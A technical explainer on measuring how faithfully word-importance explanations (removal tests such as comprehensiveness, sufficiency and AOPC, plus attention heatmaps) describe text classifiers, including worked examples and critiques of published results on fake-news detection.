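The words in the earlier example headline, "Doctors hide shocking cure", add 0.2, 0.9, 1.6 and 0.8 respectively to a bias of −1.0. Explanation A correctly ranks them "shocking", "hide", "cure", "Doctors". Explanation B ranks them "Doctors", "shocking", "cure", "hide".

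| Words deleted | Probability of "false", A's order | Probability of "false", B's order |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| top 1 | 0.711 | 0.909 |
| top 2 | 0.500 | 0.668 |
| top 3 | 0.310 | 0.475 |
| all 4 | 0.269 | 0.269 |

With $k = 2$, comprehensiveness is 0.424 for A and 0.256 for B. Keeping only the top two words gives probabilities of 0.818 and 0.690, so sufficiency is 0.107 for A and 0.234 for B. AOPC over the four steps is 0.477 for A and 0.344 for B. Decision flip is 3 for both because A's second deletion leaves the classifier at exactly 50%, so this measure does not distinguish the good explanation from the bad one.

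B's AOPC of 0.344 is worse than chance, because the average over all 24 possible orders is 0.366. Every removal score needs to be compared with chance. On FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence that supports or refutes them, DeYoung and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.212 for LIME and 0.034 for random scores. Plain gradients also beat random scores on comprehensiveness, with 0.059, but did worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.136 against 0.122).

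Figures from different papers are rarely comparable because conventions differ. Some formulas include the starting point, where nothing has been removed and the fall is zero, which would lower A's AOPC from 0.477 to 0.381. The percentages removed also vary, and small ones are meaningless for short texts, since 1% of a headline is less than a word.

### Texts with holes

The main objection to removal tests is that they run the classifier on texts unlike anything in its training data. Its behaviour on these damaged texts may tell us little about its behaviour on the original. Even single deletions raise this problem, and a sufficiency test at 1% goes much further, reducing a 300-word article to three words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that earlier evaluations typically deleted words outright or replaced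 them with fixed values, and argues for comparisons that stay close to what the model was trained on. The objection does not depend on whether the texts look like nonsense to people, which Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, say should not matter for fidelity.

Comparing with the same number of random deletions only partly controls for how strange the text becomes. Random deletions often fall on words like "the" and "of", while explanations tend to pick out content words, so the two damaged texts may not be equally strange.

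A more thorough answer is to retrain the classifier. ROAR ("remove and retrain") began as a test for image classifiers, and Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted it to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They replace the top-ranked 10% of words in every text with a mask symbol, train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance. They repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on. Because the new classifiers are trained on masked texts, the masks are no longer unfamiliar input. If performance falls further than it does with random masking, the words ranked highly by the explanation mattered.

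Redundant words can make this test fail. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a classifier might use only "great", and a faithful explanation would then highlight only "great". Once "great" is masked, the retrained classifier learns to use "liked" and performs as well as before. Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the importance scores with the new classifier after each round, so that "liked" is masked next. They checked this recursive version on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same information. It correctly removed those four informative features first, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

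They summarise the curves in one number. With $r(t)$ the performance after randomly masking a share $t$ of the words, $e(t)$ the performance after masking by importance, and $u$ the performance when everything is masked,

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int [r(t) - e(t)]\,dt}{\int [r(t) - u]\,dt}$$

A score of 0 means no better than random, and 1 means that performance fell to its minimum immediately. Across eight datasets and two kinds of network, none of the four explanation methods was consistently best. Integrated gradients needed about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, but rarely achieved higher fidelity.

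Retraining takes computing time, and it also replaces the classifier under test with a different one. The result shows which words carry information that such a classifier could learn to use, and these can differ from the words the original uses. On ISOT the difference could be large. Verma's classifier stayed accurate there without its most predictive words, so a retrained network would probably recover its accuracy unless the masking was heavy. A perfectly faithful explanation might then score little better than a random one.

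Soft masking avoids retraining. The approach comes from *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, and Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) summarize it in *When Explainability Meets Privacy*. Instead of removing a word, the test randomly sets some of the numbers in its embedding to zero. The sufficiency test keeps each number with a probability equal to the word's importance score, and the comprehensiveness test keeps it with a probability of one minus the score. For a word with a score of 0.9, about 90% of the embedding remains in the sufficiency test and 10% in the comprehensiveness test. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes the soft versions as more robust than the hard ones, which remove whole words.

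Partly blanked embeddings don't correspond to any word, though, so soft masking makes the inputs less strange but still not normal. It also lets an explanation that doesn't distinguish between words get near-perfect results on both tests. If every word has a score of 1, the sufficiency test leaves the text intact and the comprehensiveness test erases it. Evaluators who use soft masking should first rescale all the explanations to the same average score.

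### Scores that depend on the classifier

Even perfect explanations get different removal scores on different classifiers. Edin and colleagues show this with two classifiers that add up four features. One weights them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1 when all the features are present, and each classifier's weights are its correct explanation. Deleting features from largest weight to smallest gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first classifier and 0.90 for the second, purely because the second relies on fewer features.

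The highest possible AOPC also depends on how a classifier combines features. Edin and colleagues tried every removal order for two further classifiers and found a maximum of 0.6 when either feature of a pair was enough and 0.925 when both were necessary. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the maximum was around 0.3 for one real network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second.

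Their remedy is to place each score between the worst and best that any order could achieve on that text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

For "Doctors hide shocking cure" the limits are 0.264 and 0.477, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.38, while random orders average 0.48. Finding the exact limits means trying every order, and there are 24 orders for four words but more than 3.6 million for ten. Edin and colleagues instead use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five of these took about a minute for a hundred-word text, but for classifiers of news topics they had to keep a thousand.

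Normalising often changed which classifier appeared to have the more faithful explanations, but rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods on one classifier. For news topics, Kendall's correlation between the rankings before and after normalising was 0.25 for classifiers and 0.90 for methods. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared unnormalised scores across models, and question those studies' conclusions.

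Other corrections take less computation but are weaker. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* rescales sufficiency so that a blank text gets 0 and the full text gets 1. Higher is now better, the reverse of the raw measure, and on the headline A gets 0.84 and B gets 0.64. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* divides each score by the score of random explanations, so anything above 1 beats chance. Division becomes unstable when the random score is close to zero, as raw comprehensiveness was on one of DeYoung and colleagues' datasets.

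### Fake news: two networks and three explanation methods

In March 2026 Siwek and colleagues applied removal tests to fake-news classifiers. They took 44,898 articles from ISOT (21,417 real and 23,481 fake), kept 30% for testing and trained two networks. The LSTM processes an article in order and updates a memory as it goes. The CNN detects patterns in windows of five words and averages the results over the article. They explained the predictions with integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, and removed words by replacing them with the padding symbol that fills up short articles.

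| Network | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | AOPC (higher is better) | Words to flip (lower is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.441 | 9.85 | 24.3 |
| LSTM | LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.440 | 9.65 | 4.4 |
| LSTM | SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.473 | 9.47 | 4.7 |
| CNN | Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 | 4.78 | 0.2 |
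| CNN | LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 | 4.95 | 0.7 |
| CNN | SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 | 4.93 | 1.3 |

The best method depends on the network. SHAP scores best on all four fidelity measures for the LSTM, while integrated gradients scores best on all four for the CNN, where SHAP scores worst on three. This agrees with Madsen and colleagues' finding that fidelity depends on the model and the task. It would therefore be a mistake to choose a method for a new classifier because it scored best on a different one.

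The settings may also have influenced the ranking. SHAP used few masked variants for such long articles. Integrated gradients had an advantage because it started from a text made entirely of padding, the same symbol the test uses for removal. The table has no row for random scores, so we can't tell whether the weaker results beat chance.

Siwek and colleagues warn against comparing the two networks' scores. Given Edin and colleagues' results, the CNN's higher AOPC may reflect the network rather than the explanations. Siwek and colleagues also acknowledge that padding can distort the results, especially for the LSTM. In training, padding appeared only as filler for short articles, never scattered through a text.

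A deeper problem is that their formulas use the probability of "true" for every article, including those the network classifies as false. Suppose an explanation finds the right words in one real and one fake article. Deleting them from the real article lowers the probability of "true" from 0.95 to 0.55, a fall of 0.40. In the fake article, the deleted words were evidence for "false", so the probability of "true" rises from 0.05 to 0.45, which counts as a fall of −0.40. The average comprehensiveness is then zero, even though the explanation found the right words in both articles. The LSTM's scores of 0.007 to 0.086 could therefore come from poor explanations or from good ones whose effects cancelled out.

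The sufficiency scores are just as ambiguous. Perhaps the LSTM classifies a nearly blank text as fake whichever words remain. The drop in probability would then be almost 1 for real articles and almost 0 for fake ones, for an average near 0.5. All three LSTM scores are between 0.49 and 0.51.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile with the formulas. An article's probability of "true" can't fall by more than its starting value, so the average fall can't exceed the average starting probability. For an accurate classifier, that average is roughly the share of real articles, which is 48% in ISOT. Yet the CNN's AOPC reaches 0.650. Either real articles made up most of the test sample or the code measured something else, such as the probability of the predicted category.

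The comprehensiveness and AOPC scores are also hard to reconcile. Siwek and colleagues usually run AOPC up to the same $k$ words that comprehensiveness removes, so comprehensiveness should equal the last of the falls in probability that AOPC averages. For integrated gradients on the LSTM, the average fall is 0.441 and the last one is 0.014. With the same settings, the probability would have to drop sharply after a few deletions and then recover almost completely as more words were removed. It seems more likely that the two columns were computed with different settings.

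The paper gives neither $k$ nor the number of articles scored. All six averages in the "words to flip" column are multiples of 1/60, which suggests a sample of 60 articles or a multiple of 60. With 60 articles, a gap such as that between 4.95 and 4.93 words is a difference of one word across the whole sample.

Even correct formulas would not show what the networks had learned. All of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters, and one of the paper's example articles contains the phrase "reuters has not edited the statements". High comprehensiveness on this corpus may show that an explanation found the words the network uses to recognise Reuters copy. That is useful evidence of fidelity, but it does not show whether the network can recognise falsehood. If the network calls an article false because Reuters' style is absent, as in the earlier example of a missing agency name, even a faithful explanation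 will get low comprehensiveness.

### Testing the measures against random explanations

Once several fidelity measures were in use, researchers began to test the measures themselves. Chan and colleagues did so in 2022, after noticing contradictions in their own results. For the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's explanation ranked first of four by decision flip and last by sufficiency, while the reverse was true of the leave-one-out explanation.

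They reasoned that a good measure should at least give a real explanation a better score than a random one. For each of three datasets and two classifiers, they drew 8,000 pairs, each containing an explanation from an established method and a set of random scores for the same text. A measure's diagnosticity is the percentage of pairs in which the real explanation gets the better score. They also counted how many times each measure runs the classifier per text.

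| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| CORR | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Decision flip, share of words | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Decision flip, top word only | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which were the most accurate measures and needed little computation. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) chose these two measures for *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, their study of how removing attention layers from language models affects explanations, and cited Chan and colleagues' comparison as the reason.

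Removing one word seldom changes the classifier's decision, so most pairs end in a tie under the top-word version of decision flip, and a tie counts as a failure. Its 8% therefore doesn't mean that it usually gives random explanations better scores. In the other version, even a perfect explanation may never flip the decision if the classifier assigns a blank text to the category it predicted for the full text.

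The experiment assumes that established methods nearly always beat random scores. Chan and colleagues prove that if this assumption fails with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, their estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than $\varepsilon$, but nobody knows $\varepsilon$. Some of the pairs that comprehensiveness supposedly ranked wrongly may be texts on which the method did no better than chance. Beating random scores is also easy. An evaluator usually wants to choose between LIME and SHAP, and a measure that separates LIME from noise three times out of four may not help with that choice.

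### Why the measures can contradict each other

Better experiments can't remove all the disagreement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders.

The proof is a small example, which we can picture as a four-word text with a score of 20. Deleting the first word alone lowers the score by 12, and deleting the second, third or fourth alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. When only two words remain, the score is 1 for the first and second, 7 for the second and third, 6 for the third and fourth, and 5 for the first and fourth. Three explanations compete, and the removal tests use the top two words of each:

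| Importance scores | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on exactly one measure. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match the effects of single deletions, so their infidelity is zero. But the first two words contribute almost nothing to the classifier's score without the others, so the same explanation comes last on sufficiency. It also comes last on comprehensiveness, because the third and fourth words still produce a score of 6 when the first two are removed. The classifier in this example is not unusual, since adding a word never lowers the score and dividing by 20 turns all the scores into valid probabilities. The proof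 doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in practice, though Chan and colleagues' film review example shows that real classifiers produce them.

Shanklin and colleagues reject the view that, when fidelity measures disagree, one must be right and the others must be poor approximations to it. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness each compute exactly what their formulas define, but they measure different quantities, so more data won't make them agree. The ambiguity is in the explanation, because a heatmap doesn't specify what its highlighting means. Two highlighted words could mean that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. Importance scores could also be predictions of how far the output will change, which infidelity tests.

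They conclude that evaluators must justify a measure by how people will interpret and use the explanation. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected credit applicants, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of SHAP. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

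Whether that notice is faithful depends on its purpose, because it divides responsibility for the score fairly but is a poor guide to what the applicant should check. Shanklin and colleagues don't replace SHAP with single-factor effects, because those credit neither of two factors when either alone would trigger a penalty.

Their argument leaves open whether some choices, such as what replaces a deleted word, depend on the purpose of the evaluation or are just sources of measurement error. Their framework also covers only tests of a fixed model, which excludes ROAR. And if several measures are legitimate, an evaluator can try them all and publish the one on which a favourite method scores best, so the justification for choosing a measure carries weight only if it comes before the results.

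### Choosing and reporting measures

For a classifier that flags news articles, the considerations above lead to a procedure like this:

1. Write down how people will read the explanation. If a fact-checker will take the highlights to mean "the warning depends on these words", use comprehensiveness. If the highlights stand in for the article, so that someone reads only them, use sufficiency. If readers will compare the shades of a heatmap, use correlation or infidelity. Make this choice before computing any scores.

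2. Follow the predicted category, whichever it is, and report articles classified as true and as false separately. This prevents the cancellation that may affect Siwek and colleagues' results. It also shows whether the explanations work for only one category, as they might if the classifier calls an article false because something is missing.

3. State the number or percentage of words removed, what replaced them, whether the score is a probability or a logit, and how decision flip treats texts that never flip. As with correlations, run the test with at least two replacements.

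4. Score random explanations on the same texts. For short texts, give the best and worst achievable scores too. Normalise AOPC before comparing different classifiers, or don't make the comparison. For ranking methods on one classifier, the raw scores are usually enough.

5. Give the number of texts and an interval for the difference between methods, computed text by text. Repeat LIME and SHAP with different random seeds; Tropeano and colleagues average over three.

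6. Test the whole set-up on a case with a known answer. One option is to add a distinctive word to the training articles of one category, confirm that the classifier now relies on it, and see whether the explanation ranks it first. Madsen and colleagues consider this the most valid of the alternatives to ROAR that they review, but it shows only that a method can find the kind of shortcut somebody planted.

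7. Report a second measure, and don't average it with the first. Dhaini and colleagues combine four fidelity measures into a single score, after stretching each to run from 0 to 1 across the results being compared. That is convenient for a large experiment, but an explanation with high comprehensiveness and poor sufficiency can end up level with one that is mediocre on both. For a fact-checker they are very different. With the first, the highlighted words mattered to the verdict but don't account for it alone, so the rest of the article needs reading too.

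## Whether attention heatmaps explain a classifier's decision

An attention heatmap shows weights that the classifier itself uses, whereas LIME's coefficients come from a second model. But each weight applies to a position in the text, and by the time the classifier applies it, the numbers stored at that position usually reflect other words too. Labelling the weight with the original word may therefore credit the wrong one.

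### What an attention weight multiplies

Most experiments in this dispute used the same design. An encoder turns the word embeddings into one list of numbers per position, called a hidden state. The usual encoder was a BiLSTM, which reads the text once in each direction, so every hidden state can carry information from the whole text. An attention layer averages the hidden states $h_i$ using the weights $\alpha_i$, and a final linear layer converts the average into a logit. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that this logit is also the weighted average of the logits $z_i$ that the positions would produce alone:

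$$z = w^{\top}\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Bigr) + b = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i, \qquad z_i = w^{\top}h_i + b$$

Suppose the attention weights for the headline "Doctors hide shocking cure" are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. If the encoder keeps the words separate, the positions' logits for "false" might be 0, 0, 4 and 0, which gives a weighted sum of 2.4 and a probability of 92%. Swapping the weights of "Doctors" and "shocking" cuts the sum to 0.4 and the probability to 60%. If the encoder has instead spread the signal from "shocking" across the headline, the logits might be 2.3, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.2. The same swap then cuts the sum only from 2.43 to 2.33, and the probability changes by less than one percentage point. Both classifiers have the same heatmap, but moving the large weight to another position changes the probability substantially only in the first.

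Even in the first classifier, a word's attention weight doesn't measure how much it contributes to the decision. "Hide" has a weight of 0.2 but contributes nothing because the logit at its position is zero.

### Merging layers and heads

Transformers have many more attention weights to choose from. The standard version of BERT, a transformer that many text classifiers build on, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Every head computes a weight from each position to every other position, so each text produces 144 square tables of weights. Madsen and colleagues left attention out of their transformer tests because there is no single accepted way to turn these tables into one score per word.

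*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) describes three ways. The simplest takes the last layer's weights from the classification token, a special position whose final state the classifier reads. This ignores all the mixing in earlier layers. Attention rollout tries to trace that mixing. It averages the heads in each layer into one table $A$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the shortcut that carries each position's numbers past the attention step, and multiplies the layers together:

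$$R = \tilde A^{(L)} \cdots \tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(A^{(\ell)} + I\bigr)$$

Suppose a two-layer model processes the text "Reuters said". In the first layer, "said" attends to "Reuters" with a weight of 0.8. In the second, the classification token attends to "said" with a weight of 0.9 and to "Reuters" with a weight of 0. Each token's remaining weight goes to itself. The last-layer heatmap then scores "said" at 0.9 and "Reuters" at 0, while rollout scores them at 0.27 and 0.18, because some of the information the classification token receives from "said" came from "Reuters".

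*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) explains that rollout treats all heads as equally important, assumes that information combines linearly and skips the nonlinear steps between attention layers. Rollout also ignores the size of the vectors that the attention weights multiply, and *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a proposed correction for this. The third method multiplies each last-layer attention weight by the gradient of the predicted category's logit with respect to that weight. Unlike the other two, it takes the category into account and can give negative scores.

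### Different heatmaps, same prediction

Jain and Wallace began the dispute in February 2019 with two experiments. They first computed Kendall's correlation between attention weights and two other kinds of importance score, leave-one-out and gradients. For comparison, they also trained classifiers whose encoder processes each word separately. The ranges cover the two categories in each dataset:

| Dataset | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, words kept separate |
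|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 0.32–0.35 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |

Noise from unimportant words could lower Kendall's correlation, but Jain and Wallace reply that it should also have lowered the correlation between leave-one-out and gradients, which was on average more than 0.2 higher. The last column supports them, since attention agrees much better with gradients when the encoder doesn't mix words. The experiment shows that attention is a poor substitute for these scores in a BiLSTM, but not which is wrong when they disagree, because neither comparison score is a known correct answer and leave-one-out misses redundant words.

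In the second experiment, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the output by no more than 0.01. They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, they found alternatives close to that maximum. In the film review mentioned earlier, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was". Shuffling that review's weights typically moved the output by 0.006. In hospital notes that the classifier labelled as describing diabetes, however, a few words were strong evidence, and shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably.

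This result shows that a heatmap can change a lot without changing the decision. The word "waste" may still have mattered, because the hidden state at "was" may carry information from it.

### How many weights must go before the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention, checking only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, whatever words those states represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one and reran the final layer. Their classifiers sorted questions into ten topics or predicted review ratings on five- or ten-point scales.

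Some of the classifiers applied their final attention layer to sentences. Removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision in only 9% to 14% of texts, although most texts had few sentences. When removing that sentence and removing a random one had different effects, the highest-weighted sentence usually had the larger effect, so the weights were informative.

Serrano and Smith then removed positions from the highest attention weight down until the decision flipped, and compared this with other orders. Removing by attention weight usually flipped the decision sooner than removing at random. But in every model whose encoder combined information from different words, ordering by the gradient with respect to each weight flipped the decision sooner than attention at least 1.6 times as often as attention did so sooner than the gradient. For some combinations of model and order, at least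 half the texts kept their category until nearly every position was gone. Far fewer removals were enough when the encoder combined only neighbouring words, and fewer still when it processed each word separately. With separate processing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

The test may account for part of the gradients' advantage, because gradients measure the effect on the predicted category, while an attention weight can be high for a position that supports a rival category. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their definition of importance is strict in this way. Even when the decision flips only after many weights are zeroed, the top-ranked words may still have mattered, because zeroing a weight removes one hidden state and leaves traces of the word in the others. The experiment still shows that attention often fails to find the smallest set of hidden states that supports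 a decision.

### Weights that a model could learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in August 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained classifier computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for each text. It is unsurprising that they found alternatives, since an average film review has 179 weights and they had only one output to preserve. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

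"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the classifiers needed attention by retraining them with equal weights on every position. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. The paper dropped AG News and its other news dataset from further tests, concluding that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This check is useful for any classifier of this design, because if equal weights work just as well, the learned weights shown in the heatmap can't be essential to its accuracy.

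Next they trained a complete rival model to copy the original's predictions $\hat y$ while using different weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the rival and $b$ the original. With two categories, the total variation distance (TVD) is the change in probability. KL measures how far apart the two models' attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards the rival for having different weights from the original. On IMDb, one rival's weights reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, while its probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average and its F1 score was 0.905. These figures show that attention can change a lot without affecting performance, although Madsen and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that it can't.

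Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave both sets of weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. On IMDb, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival's. The original weights therefore carry information about which words help with the task, but this does not show that the original BiLSTM relied on those words. The rival's heatmap may also be faithful to the rival, which is a different model. Madsen and colleagues object that changing the training objective means the test is no longer about the standard classifier.

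Attention heatmaps could mislead auditors, because a developer could train a classifier whose heatmap hides the words it depends on. Tutek and Šnajder cite work in which Pruthi and colleagues did something similar without losing accuracy.

Attention does better in Madsen and colleagues' own retraining test, which uses a scale where 0 means no better than random and 1 is the maximum. Attention in a BiLSTM scored 0.30 on IMDb, compared with 0.03 for plain gradients and 0.33 for integrated gradients. On single sentences from film reviews, attention scored 0.16 and integrated gradients 0.38. These results are compatible with Jain and Wallace's, because attention can point to informative words even when changing the attention weights afterwards has little effect on the output.

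### Heatmaps that move

Training starts from random numbers, and a different random seed can produce a classifier with similar accuracy but a different heatmap. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models per dataset to measure this. The attention weights were fairly stable for short film-review sentences but varied widely for hospital notes of patients without diabetes. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found a similar problem in transformers that generate text. Heads in the middle layers varied most between training runs, and deeper models varied more. Training with weight decay, which discourages large parameters, made the heads more stable.

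Variation between seeds is weak evidence against fidelity, since each heatmap could correctly describe its own classifier. It is more worrying if a heatmap changes after a small edit to the text, because the classifier is the same. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, tested both kinds of change, along with small random noise in one word's embedding. They placed an attention layer on top of BERT and replaced one word per text with its closest synonym. The average divergence between the heatmaps before and after the replacement ranged from 0.32 to 0.63 across four datasets, out of a maximum of 0.69. With the embedding noise, it was only 0.005 to 0.036.

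SEAT, which stands for "stable and explainable attention", learns replacement weights $\tilde w$ for the ordinary weights $w$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[D_1\bigl(y(\tilde w),\,y(w)\bigr) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{top-}k}(w,\tilde w) + \lambda_1 \max_{\|\delta\|\le R} D_2\bigl(y(\tilde w),\,y(\tilde w+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term in SEAT's training objective keeps the predictions $y$ close to the original ones. The second keeps the attention weights of the top $k$ words close to their original values. The third trains the model to resist the small change $\delta$ to the weights that most disturbs the prediction. After a synonym swap, SEAT's heatmap changed by at most about 0.00001. Its F1 scores were within 0.005 of ordinary attention's on three datasets and 0.06 higher on the fourth.

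Such extreme stability is hard to reconcile with the second term. If swapping in a synonym changes the ordinary heatmap almost completely but barely changes SEAT's, SEAT's top words can't match the ordinary ones both before and after the swap. The classifier can also be unstable. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, changing "film" to "movie" and "horrible" to "terrible" moved the ordinary classifier's prediction from 99.9% negative to 59% positive, while the heatmap changed by only 0.012.

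Hu and colleagues also report better comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and conclude that SEAT is more faithful. But comprehensiveness is usually defined as a fall in probability, which can't exceed 1, and some of their scores are above 6, so they must use a different scale. They also compare differently trained models, and Edin and colleagues showed that raw removal scores can mislead in that case.

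### Making the weights matter

Tutek and Šnajder had tried a different remedy two years earlier. They suspected that BiLSTM attention is hard to interpret because nothing in training forces a hidden state to keep information about its own word. One of their fixes, called tying, penalises the distance between each hidden state and the embedding $e_i$ of the word at that position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i - e_i\rVert^2$$

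$T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ here sets the strength of the penalty. Another fix is to train the encoder to predict masked words from their context as well as to classify the text. Simply attaching the embedding to the hidden state had little effect on most datasets.

With tying, shuffling the weights lowered the F1 score by 14.6 points instead of 3.9 on AG News, and by 43.3 instead of 13.4 on IMDb. Tying itself lowered the score by about one point on each dataset. It also reduced how much the signal spread across positions. In the ordinary AG News classifier, a single position alone gave the correct category an average probability of 0.89. Tying lowered that to 0.62, so fewer positions could produce the verdict alone.

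Tutek and Šnajder regard this fragility as desirable, because it leaves fewer alternative heatmaps that give the same prediction. SEAT's third term does the opposite, training the classifier to keep its prediction when the attention weights change. A classifier that ignored its attention weights would satisfy that term perfectly, but its heatmap would explain nothing. A classifier can meet both aims only if its prediction resists tiny changes to the weights but responds to large ones, so an evaluator of a "stable" attention method should also shuffle the weights and check that the prediction changes.

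Fragility to changes in attention doesn't alone guarantee fidelity either. Tutek and Šnajder use human judgement to define the relevant words, so their test of fidelity partly measures plausibility, and they say that their fixes are not foolproof. Their preliminary results for deeper encoders are also discouraging for ordinary attention. On AG News, shuffling the attention weights lowered the score by 3.9 points with one BiLSTM layer, 0.3 with two and 0.1 with three.

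### Tests on transformer classifiers

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026) still described the question as contested. In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) directly compared explanations of transformer classifiers. They removed 10% to 90% of the tokens from texts that BERT had classified, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the fall in probability. A good explanation gives a large area when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first and a small area when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first. If the scores were random, the two areas would be about the same.

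| Method | Amazon reviews, top first | Amazon reviews, bottom first | Film-review sentences, top first | Film-review sentences, bottom first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.424 | 0.133 | 0.386 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | 0.327 | 0.166 | 0.329 | 0.373 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.054 | 0.707 | 0.109 | 0.681 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.461 | 0.089 | 0.432 | 0.215 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.058 | 0.654 | 0.147 |

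Last-layer attention contains information about which tokens matter. Rollout traces the mixing of information between tokens through every layer, but it did worse than last-layer attention on both datasets. On the film-review sentences, removing the tokens rollout ranked lowest hurt the classifier's performance more than removing those it ranked highest. Relevance propagation, which passes the category's score backwards through the whole network, did better than both methods.

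The scores for attention multiplied by its gradient are so bad that they suggest a reversed sign. Reversing a ranking swaps its two scores, which would give this method 0.707 and 0.054 on Amazon reviews, slightly better than Contrast-CAT. It would also beat Contrast-CAT on the film-review sentences. One possible cause is code that takes the gradient of the training loss, which falls as the correct category's score rises. Contrast-CAT also has a built-in advantage because it generates many candidate heatmaps for each text and keeps those that do well on a deletion test.

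*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) gives another reason to consider gradients. In a preliminary look at selected sentences, raw attention weights correlated weakly and inconsistently with Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effects of words. The gradients with respect to those weights correlated more strongly.

Han and colleagues also compared each method's ranking for one category with its ranking for another. For last-layer attention and rollout, the correlation was 1.00 on all four datasets, as it must be, because neither formula depends on the category. A fact-checker who asked why an article might be false and then why it might be true would get the same heatmap both times.

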